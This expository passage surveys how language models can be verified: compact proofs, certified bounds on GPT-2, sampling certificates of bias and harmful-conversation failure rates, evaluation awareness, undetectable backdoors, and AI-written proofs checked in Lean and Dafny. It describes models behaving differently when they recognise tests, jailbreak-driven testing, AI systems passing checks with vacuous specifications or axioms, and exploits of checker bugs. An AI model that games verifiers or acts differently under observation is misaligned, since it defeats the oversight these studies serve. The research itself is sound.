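The guarantee covers sequences that the network never saw in training, whereas accuracy on a test set can only estimate performance on them. But it bounds the average accuracy over all sequences, weighted equally, so a bound of 95.3% allows errors on up to 790,000 of them. If a user only compares numbers that are close together, most of their inputs might be among those sequences, and the bound would then guarantee little or nothing about the answers.

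If the user knows which sequences are likely, the program can often weight groups of sequences accordingly, because it bounds each group separately. Weighting cannot help with inputs outside the stated set. The theorem for K = 4 does not cover sequences of five numbers, even if the network handles them well. To prove a chatbot's accuracy, somebody would first have to specify the set of prompts and a test for a correct answer to each.

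The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but both the program and the network round their numbers. Gross and colleagues describe the two error bounds that would account for this rounding, but leave them to future work.

### Errors that nobody can explain

The attention scores for every pair of numbers form a 64-by-64 table. The part of this table that depends only on size is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest part, so a program can keep the first part and treat the rest as a small error. But computing the table requires multiplying several matrices, which takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. Replacing each matrix with a simple approximation before multiplying could shorten the proof.

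Each approximation leaves a small error with no recognisable pattern. The program has no information about how these errors combine, so its bound on the total error has to cover the worst case. When Gross and colleagues computed such a bound, it was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was trivial.

For example, if 100 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If each of six layers made the bound ten times looser, the final bound would be a million times too loose.

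Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network largely cancel. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem. They suggest arguing about typical cases instead of worst cases, but such an argument would not prove the bound.

### Adding numbers and composing permutations

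The networks that find the largest number lack the layers of ReLU neurons that ordinary transformers have alongside attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer of 512 such neurons in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning that it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 59.

The layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. For example, 100 equal rectangles covering the range from −π to π would give a total error of at most about 0.2, whichever two numbers the network is adding.

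This bounds, for all inputs, the difference between the layer's output and the ideal integral, and the computation required grows only linearly with the number of weights. The bound is not vacuous, because it is smaller than the quantity the layer computes. However, it doesn't directly give the accuracy of the whole network, which can be found by brute force because there are only 3,481 input pairs.

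Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did bound the accuracy of whole networks. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to compose permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to compose. The verifier receives the weights and an explanation that labels each neuron with its role, and works as follows:

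1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of every other score in the idealised network. The idealised network is so symmetrical that one run gives this margin for all 14,400 pairs.
3. For each pair, it bounds how much the real network's scores could reduce the margin. If the margin is 10 and the differences can remove at most 8, the real network must also be right.
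4. It outputs the share of pairs for which the margin is large enough.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee did not match the explanation. Without these mismatched networks, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

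Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, and its accuracy bound was 0% for all 100 networks. That explanation had previously passed experiments in which researchers altered parts of a network and observed the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results also supported the explanation. A high bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those experiments were. But a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, since the verifier may make poor use of it.

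### Explanations from an untrusted source

Wu and colleagues require their verifier's output to be a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever explanation it receives. The verifier therefore can't take the explanation's claims for granted, because it would then repeat any false accuracy figure it was given. It uses the explanation's labels only to build the idealised network, then uses the real weights to measure how far the real network is from it. If the labels are wrong, the two networks are usually far apart and the bound falls, often to 0%.

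A language model could therefore write the labels without having to be trusted, but the verifier, the theorem behind it and the computer that runs it must still be trusted. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any other method. They are well suited to that role because the source of the explanation doesn't have to be trusted.

Automation matters because researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe meant to prove that a model has a low average error, or loss, on its training data. The recipe uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in every layer of the model as a combination of features from one shared list. The test model has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories.

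At each layer, the recipe multiplies the previous layer's error bound by the most that the layer can magnify a difference, then adds the layer's own error. If each layer could triple a difference, the bound on an initial error would grow 81-fold over four layers. The recipe also introduces error by treating the strongest feature at each neuron as if it acted alone. On average, that feature accounts for 30% of the total strength of the features there. A different training method raised this to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate.

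The bound for the full model is still vacuous. It is non-vacuous within a single layer of ReLU neurons, but we can infer little from this about the stories the model writes.

### Worst-case proofs about GPT-2

Other researchers have returned to local properties to verify larger language models. Many use zonotopes, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Like the straight-line bounds for ReLU neurons, zonotopes preserve the relationships between quantities that vary together. For example, if one value is 1 + β and another is 1 − β, with the same β, their sum is exactly 2.

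*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this method to language models with CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition. Verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but not complete.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a related method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under every change up to a small radius in the input's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. With a radius of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples when it multiplied its error estimate by a safety factor of 1.5, and 40% with a factor of 2.

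The factor of 2 was necessary because the smaller factor had allowed some false certificates. With the larger factor, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates. This is good evidence, but a guarantee that depends on a factor chosen by testing is weaker than a proof. The certified neighbourhoods are also so small that most of them probably contain no other text, since each token has one fixed embedding. The certificates therefore provide little information about how GPT-2 responds to a rephrased question.

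*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead checks a small circuit in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has three connections and decides how to close a quotation. The property is that it makes the same decision as a short reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a stated set. To make this feasible, the method removes the model's normalisation steps after training and replaces some of its attention heads with programs. The result is exact for the modified circuit on those prompts but is not a proof about the original GPT-2.

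*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, an October 2026 review of attacks on language models and defences against them, reports that formal verification so far works only for small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That may be right for narrow local properties. For accuracy over a whole set of inputs, the bound is already vacuous at 33 million parameters, and the verifiers failed even on local properties for many of the competition's much smaller vision transformers.

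## Statistical bounds on the failure rate of large language models

Proofs based on a model's weights give only vacuous accuracy bounds, even for language models far smaller than a commercial chatbot. A tester who can only send prompts and read responses can still bound how often a chatbot fails, regardless of how it works inside. The bound comes from random sampling, so it has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

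The tester first chooses a *prompt distribution*, which is a rule for drawing prompts at random, and a check for whether a response is a failure. Together these form the specification. The tester then draws n prompts independently, runs the model on each, and counts the failures. The tester uses this count to bound p, the probability that the model fails on a new prompt from the same distribution.

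### The bound after a test with no failures

If a model fails each of n independently drawn tests with probability p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks quickly as p grows. With n = 3,000, a model that fails 0.2% of the time would pass every test only about once in 400 attempts.

Let δ be the chance of error that the tester accepts. The bound is the failure rate at which a clean test has probability exactly δ:

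(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If a model passes all n independent tests, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − δ that its failure rate p is at most 1 − δ^(1/n). A model with a higher failure rate would pass them all with probability less than δ. For n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.1%.

The 95% confidence means that testers who follow this procedure will announce a false bound at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular model meets the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the bound was before the test.

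If a model produces no failures in n samples, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. A test of 3,000 samples with no failures therefore gives a bound of 0.1%, which still permits about 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses takes about 300 million samples with no failures. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional samples than lowering the bound this much. The original 3,000 samples already give 99.9% confidence in a bound of 0.23%.

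The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) extends the same reasoning to cases where the model fails some tests. Its upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of observing that many failures or fewer is δ, and its lower bound is the value at which the probability of observing that many or more is δ. A tester who wants both bounds uses δ/2 for each. For 50 samples without a failure and δ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. Several published studies use 50 samples per certificate, so none of their certificates can show that the failure rate is below 7.1%.

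### Bias and dangerous conversations

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) applies this method to social bias. Each model completes each of 250 unfinished sentences about professions twice, once about a man and once about a woman. The model fails if a bias detector finds that the two completions treat the man and the woman differently.

The random part of each prompt is a prefix to the request. One distribution uses random tokens. Another mixes and alters known *jailbreaks*, texts meant to bypass a model's safety training. A third adds numerical noise to a jailbreak's embeddings, which requires the ability to feed embeddings to the model directly. For each sentence and distribution, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 samples and computed a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased pair. They tested nine models, and the table gives averages over the 250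 sentences for four of them.

| Model | Unbiased, no added text | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Interval, random tokens | Interval, jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 looks immune to the fixed jailbreak, but variations on it produced biased answers, which a benchmark with a fixed list of prompts would have missed. Each certificate has a 5% chance of error, so up to a dozen of the 250 behind each interval could be wrong, and the averages don't show this uncertainty. Refusals also count as unbiased, and several models scored well partly by refusing to answer.

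*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) extends the method to whole conversations. Its specification covers 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Each scenario has a harmful goal and 100 milder questions related to it. A random process picks a sequence of these questions, and the model fails if any of its responses reveals the information sought. The paper uses four such processes. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, two follow chains of related questions, and the last adapts to the model's refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the responses.

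The evaluation covered six models, with 50 conversations per scenario and process. In the cybercrime scenarios, Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest failure rates, with a median interval of 0–7.1% for two of the four processes. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 72–94% for random questions with jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate depended more on the process, with intervals ranging from 3–21% to 20–47%.

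Wang and colleagues also sent every question separately, outside any conversation. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate in this test by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 cybercrime specifications. Models often refused a question on its own but answered it after several others. When the test used fixed five-question conversations instead, the bound exceeded the failure rate by that margin in only 22 specifications, so most of the difference came from asking questions within a conversation rather than from sampling many conversations.

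All these models are now old, and a certificate applies only to the version the tester sampled. The specifications are easier to reuse. *Lumos* (2025) writes them as short programs that draw a random prompt, query the model, pass the responses to a judge and return true or false. Anyone can run the same program on a newer model.

### Bounds without a chance of error

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can bound the chance of a bad response without relying on random sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one prompt at a time by exploring the tree of possible responses, in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

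The program always extends the most probable unfinished response, and sends finished ones to a checker. In one small example, the prompt asks for a command that lists files, and a response fails if it contains certain dangerous commands. After eight runs of the model, the probabilities divide up as follows:

- Three finished responses pass, with probabilities 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10.
- One finished response, which deletes a directory, fails. Its probability is 0.09.
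- The remaining 0.33 belongs to responses that the program has not yet resolved.

The model would pass with probability 0.58 if every unresolved response failed and 0.91 if they all passed, so the true value lies between these two numbers. Further exploration can only narrow the range. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves every response above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

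The BEAVER evaluation covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions that press the model to misbehave. A prompt counts as risky if the model fails on it with probability above 10%, and otherwise as safe. On the toxicity task, BEAVER showed that 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, it showed that 54 were risky and 142 were safe.

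Across the five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on this task as a verifier based on sampling. But that verifier adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, counting each one only once. Ordinary statistics would do much better. If a model fails on a prompt 70% of the time, ten samples are almost always enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails more than 10% of the time. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its verdict has no chance of statistical error.

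The program's "safe" verdicts are weak because they allow a failure rate of up to 10%. To prove a rate below 0.1%, it would have to resolve responses that account for at least 99.9% of the probability. On toxicity, it left an average of 22% unresolved for Qwen3-4B, even with responses limited to 32 tokens. A tester can reach the 0.1% bound for a single prompt by sampling 3,000 responses of any length and finding no failures.

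Exploring the tree is more useful for proving that a rare failure can happen. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that if no sample fails, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero. Their program steers its search towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the search is steered poorly, so the method can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

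Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Nazeri and colleagues also sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A specification therefore has to fix the temperature too, and BEAVER's results hold only at 1.0.

The two approaches can also be used together. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random, so they could apply Clopper–Pearson to the number that BEAVER classified as risky. In the privacy task, a model fails if it outputs one of 3,294 real email addresses from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution they sampled are risky for each of the five models.

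### Prompts that differ from the test

A certificate covers only the distribution in its specification. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt and never on any other. If these prompts make up 0.05% of the test distribution, a test with 3,000 samples has about a one in five chance of missing them all. The test would then find no failures and give a bound of 0.1%, which is true for that distribution. If the same prompts make up 5% of real use, the model will fail 50 times as often as the bound allows.

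More samples can compensate for a limited mismatch between the prompts in the test and those in use. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the bound, and ten times as many samples without a failure restore the original bound. But someone has to justify the factor of ten, and no such factor exists for an attacker who searches for prompts that work. The choice of test prompts greatly changed Mistral-7B's results on the same 250 sentences, with an average interval of 92–100% for random tokens and 22–42% for jailbreak mixtures. Chaudhary and colleagues state that even tests with the mixtures measure average behaviour, not the worst case.

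A tester can also invalidate the guarantee by using the samples to choose what to certify. If a developer tries 20 versions of a system on the same samples and certifies the best, its result may be due to chance. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this but requires about twice as many samples. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) keeps the examples that help generate candidates separate from those that certify them.

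### Judges that make mistakes

For most failures that matter in a chatbot, the check is itself a model, and its mistakes carry over into the certificate. If this model detects at least half of all failures, the true failure rate can be up to twice the bound. If it consistently misses one kind of failure, a larger test will miss more failures of that kind and still produce a tighter bound.

The bias detector that Chaudhary and colleagues used agreed with people in 76% of cases. If the detector finds no bias in 50 samples from a model, the certificate gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the share of pairs that the detector would judge biased. If the detector also disagreed with people on 24% of the pairs, people might find bias in up to 31% of them. BEAVER's bounds on toxicity have the same weakness, since they are exact only with respect to the classifier that scores the responses.

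More data does help here if its labels are reliable. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* tests the judge itself, counting the labelled attacks it misses and applying the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. By the formula for clean tests, 300 labelled attacks with no misses would bound the miss rate at about 1%. The labels then become part of the trusted base. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models with imperfect judges, warns that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

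### Models that recognise tests

The sampling argument assumes that a model responds to a prompt in a test as it would in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, threatens this assumption. If test prompts look different from real ones, a model can behave well in the test but badly in use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear classifier to the internal activity of six models. For each model, the classifier scored a test prompt higher than a real one more than 70% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results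 would not have been reliable.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews studies, all conducted in English, that found small effects on behaviour. In one, by Sheshadri and colleagues, only five of 25 models had a *compliance gap* above 1%. This gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, models that mentioned the test behaved much as they otherwise would.

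These findings are reassuring about large changes in behaviour, but less so for a certified failure rate of 0.1%, because a gap of 0.9% would fall below Sheshadri and colleagues' threshold and still be nine times the certified rate. More samples would not reveal the gap, since the model would recognise the extra tests too. Drawing test prompts from real use removes the clues in their wording, although an agent may still notice that its files or websites are fake.

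### Behaviour that no feasible test can find

A model may also misbehave only on inputs that someone has secretly chosen. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant such behaviour, called a *backdoor*, in any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the classifier cannot detect the backdoor with any feasible amount of computation. For certain training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights and the training data.

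A test with no failures still gives a true bound on the failure rate of a model with a backdoor, because inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never appear in a random sample. But the bound offers no protection against someone who knows the trigger, and no tester could draw enough samples to change that.

The stronger version also limits verifiers that read the weights. If a fast verifier never accepted a network with one of these backdoors but often accepted honest networks from the same training method, its verdicts would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. A fast verifier that never accepts the backdoored networks must therefore reject nearly all the honest ones too, unless it receives extra evidence about the training. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove this version only for particular training methods, which do not include those used to train current language models.

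*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by tampering with training data lack cryptographic protection against detection, so it may be possible to find them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) show in *Oblivious defense in ML models* that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

Suppose a network should compute f(x), which multiplies x by a fixed number and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. To get f(x), the user picks a random number r, asks the network for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question taken alone is completely random, so it almost never contains an attacker's trigger. If sampling has shown that the network errs on at most 0.1% of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time for *every* x, including one the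 attacker chose. This works because the right answer to one question follows from the answers to two random ones. Nobody knows a similar rule for the open-ended questions that people ask a chatbot.

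## Programs and proofs written by AI and checked by a small program

People can sometimes rely on a language model's output without knowing how often the model fails. For example, a model can write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. As with the proofs that Amin's interpreter requires, a valid proof holds even if the model that wrote it is error-prone or adversarial.

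A small program can check an AI's proof because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which applies a fixed rule to earlier ones. Whoever writes the proof has to pick useful steps from endless possibilities, while the checker only confirms that each step follows its rule. For example, if a step concludes that a ≤ c because a ≤ b and b ≤ c, the checker confirms that earlier steps established both inequalities, with the same b in each.

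In Lean, the small program that checks proofs is the *kernel*. ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?* that it contains only what it needs to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The rest of Lean is much larger and helps people and AI systems write proofs. A bug there can waste their time, but it shouldn't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

### From specification to accepted program

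Producing a verified program in Lean takes six steps:

1. A person states the specification as a theorem, such as "for every list of numbers, the output of Sort is in ascending order".
2. The AI writes Sort and a proof of the theorem. The proof usually consists of *tactics*, commands such as "use induction on the length of the list".
3. Lean runs the tactics, which produce a full proof in the kernel's language.
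4. The kernel checks every step of the full proof.
5. A person or a script checks which axioms the proof uses.
6. Lean's compiler turns Sort into a program that a computer can run.

The axiom check is necessary because Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that can stand in for the proof of any statement. *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025) introduces it to beginners with a theorem that 2 = 2. Lean warns about the placeholder, but an AI could also add the whole theorem as an axiom under a harmless name, and the kernel would accept the resulting proof even though it would be worthless.

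Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust programs. In both, a person gives a procedure an "ensures" clause, which states what must be true when the procedure finishes. The AI writes the code and adds hints, such as a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. The tool translates the specification, code and hints into logical formulas and passes them to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that would violate the specification or shows that none exist.

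*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that covers Dafny, Verus and Lean, contrasts the solver-based approach of the first two with Lean's tactics. A solver fills in many small steps, so the AI has less to write. But a small kernel doesn't normally recheck the solver's result, so more code has to be trusted.

| What must be correct | Lean | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Theorem and its definitions | "Ensures" clauses and their definitions | "Ensures" clauses and their definitions |
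| Proof check | Kernel, and the software it runs on | Translation into formulas, and the solver | Translation into formulas, and the solver |
| Assumptions | Axioms | Anything the code tells Dafny to assume | Anything the code tells Verus to assume |
| Running program | Lean's compiler and runtime | Translation into a language such as Python or Rust, and that language's tools | Rust compiler |

Solvers are large programs and contain errors. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver, could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. The company found the bug while testing its own verifier.

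### A sorter that returns nothing

The class register's specification needed a second clause to exclude a program that always returns an empty list. Without such a clause, Dafny accepts this program for sorting numbers:

```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The second line is the specification, which requires each number in the output r to be no larger than the numbers after it. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it meets the requirement. The verifier and the proof are both correct.

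The missing clause is:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs and ignores the order, so the output must now be a rearrangement of the input. For the input [7], the program returns a list without the 7. The claim is therefore false, so no valid proof of it exists and Dafny rejects the program.

For whole numbers, these two clauses are an unusually good specification because they determine the output completely. Each input has exactly one rearrangement in ascending order. But if the list contains pupils and their marks, and the specification asks for the same pupils in ascending order of marks, pupils with equal marks could come out in any order, even if the teacher wanted them to stay in alphabetical order.

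The specification also doesn't limit the running time. A program could try every rearrangement of the list until it finds one in ascending order. Dafny would accept a proof that this program always finishes with the right answer. With 20 different numbers, the program might have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, which would take 77 years at a billion per second.

### What "verified" means in benchmark scores

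Benchmarks for verified code differ in what they give the model. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) provides the specification, and the model must write the code and the proof. It has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, according to a comparison in *P³* (2026). In two other benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, the model must write the specification as well, in Lean. VERINA's tasks are hand-picked, while CLEVER adapts short programming exercises from an older benchmark, HumanEval. *P³* introduces a benchmark that draws on real software libraries.

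*VeriContest* (2026) uses 946 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each comes with a description in English, a Verus specification that experts reviewed, a Rust program that the site accepted, and a proof that the program meets the specification. *VeriContest* also includes deliberately wrong outputs, which a good specification must reject. For the sorter, an example would be an empty output for the input [7].

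*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 92.18% of problems. When given both the specification and the code, it wrote a correct proof for 13.95%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and newer models are stronger, so the proof figure is probably already too low for current models.

Doing everything from the English description is harder still. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.51% of the LeetCode problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with one attempt per problem, succeeded on 1.88%. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report 7.79% for their system, VCG, which divides the work between seven agents built on Opus 4.7. VCG can repair a failed proof, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

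A much higher score can be weaker evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues also used Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" clause, so Dafny had proved only basic facts about them, such as that they always finish. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separately written specification. The figure was similarly low on two harder benchmarks.

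The earlier system's prompt explains this result. The example program in the prompt has no "ensures" clause and states the expected results as tests instead. During the proof, Dafny assumes that these tests pass, and it checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the score rather than the system, because nobody had asked the system for the kind of proof that "verified" suggests.

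One proposed check quickly and automatically rejects a program unless at least one "ensures" clause mentions something defined in the specification. This catches missing specifications but not weak ones. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any output that is at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes both Dafny and the new check. The check can also reject a good program whose "ensures" clause states the whole requirement directly.

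### Can AI write the specification?

In VCG, an AI also writes the specification, and the system releases only programs that pass both Dafny and the new check. Hidden tests still found errors in 11.48% of the verified programs on short Rust exercises, and in 14.82% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. If the tests and the tools are correct, in roughly one case in eight the proof was valid but the specification did not capture the problem. The true share may be higher, because the tests can't find every error. These problems are also short and clearly described, and most real software is harder to specify.

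A system that revises its work until the verifier accepts it may drift towards weak specifications, since these are the easiest to prove. Before VCG's release, Vempaty and colleagues estimated that about 27% of its verified components failed the new check, though they caution that confirming this would require the original records. One component's specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the component always returned 0.

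A better way to test a specification is to run it. VeriContest includes a method, Post2Exe, that turns the "ensures" clause into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. If the clause accepts an incorrect output, it is too weak. A single example would have exposed the empty sorter this way. The method requires trusted examples, but a person can often judge an example more easily than a formula.

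### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, many of them claimed solutions to open problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The rest have only the model's written argument.

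OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that the company found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. A proof checker's kernel reliably catches sign errors, which human readers often miss.

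Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

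Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI released only the results it considered significant. This selection doesn't affect the correctness of the Lean proofs, since a valid proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it. It does matter for the other manuscripts, because the more arguments a model produces, the more likely it is that a wrong one will look convincing enough to publish.

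A Lean proof helps outsiders only if they can see it, or at least trust whoever ran the checker. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians therefore can't check it.

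### A correct Lean proof of a different argument

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after starting from smooth conditions. It published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two and finds that they don't match.

They illustrate the problem with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument they wanted checked is wrong.

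The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof is no evidence for the paper's argument, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They make no claim about whether the paper's argument is right.

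Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can therefore ignore the mismatch, provided the Lean statement is faithful. But anyone who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

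Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because resolving an ambiguity can require answering an undecidable question. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to the general problem, so a mathematician can still determine whether a particular lemma matches its Lean version.

AI can help with such comparisons. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it located the extra derivative in both the paper and the code in less than four minutes. However, they had named the lemma in their question and said they suspected a mistranslation. This is good evidence that a model can help confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would find the problem unprompted or avoid false alarms.

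### False theorems that passed the checker

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. This has held for every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always does. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI help, that Lean's kernel accepted even though it contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

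The disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain complex data types. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "False", a contradiction from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

A second checker, nanoda, had not helped. It is an independent implementation of the kernel and did not contain the same bug, but according to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), Kumar had written the proof to exploit a different bug in nanoda at the same time. Two checkers with different bugs protect well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof is unlikely to trigger both bugs, but they protect less well against a proof designed to fool both checkers.

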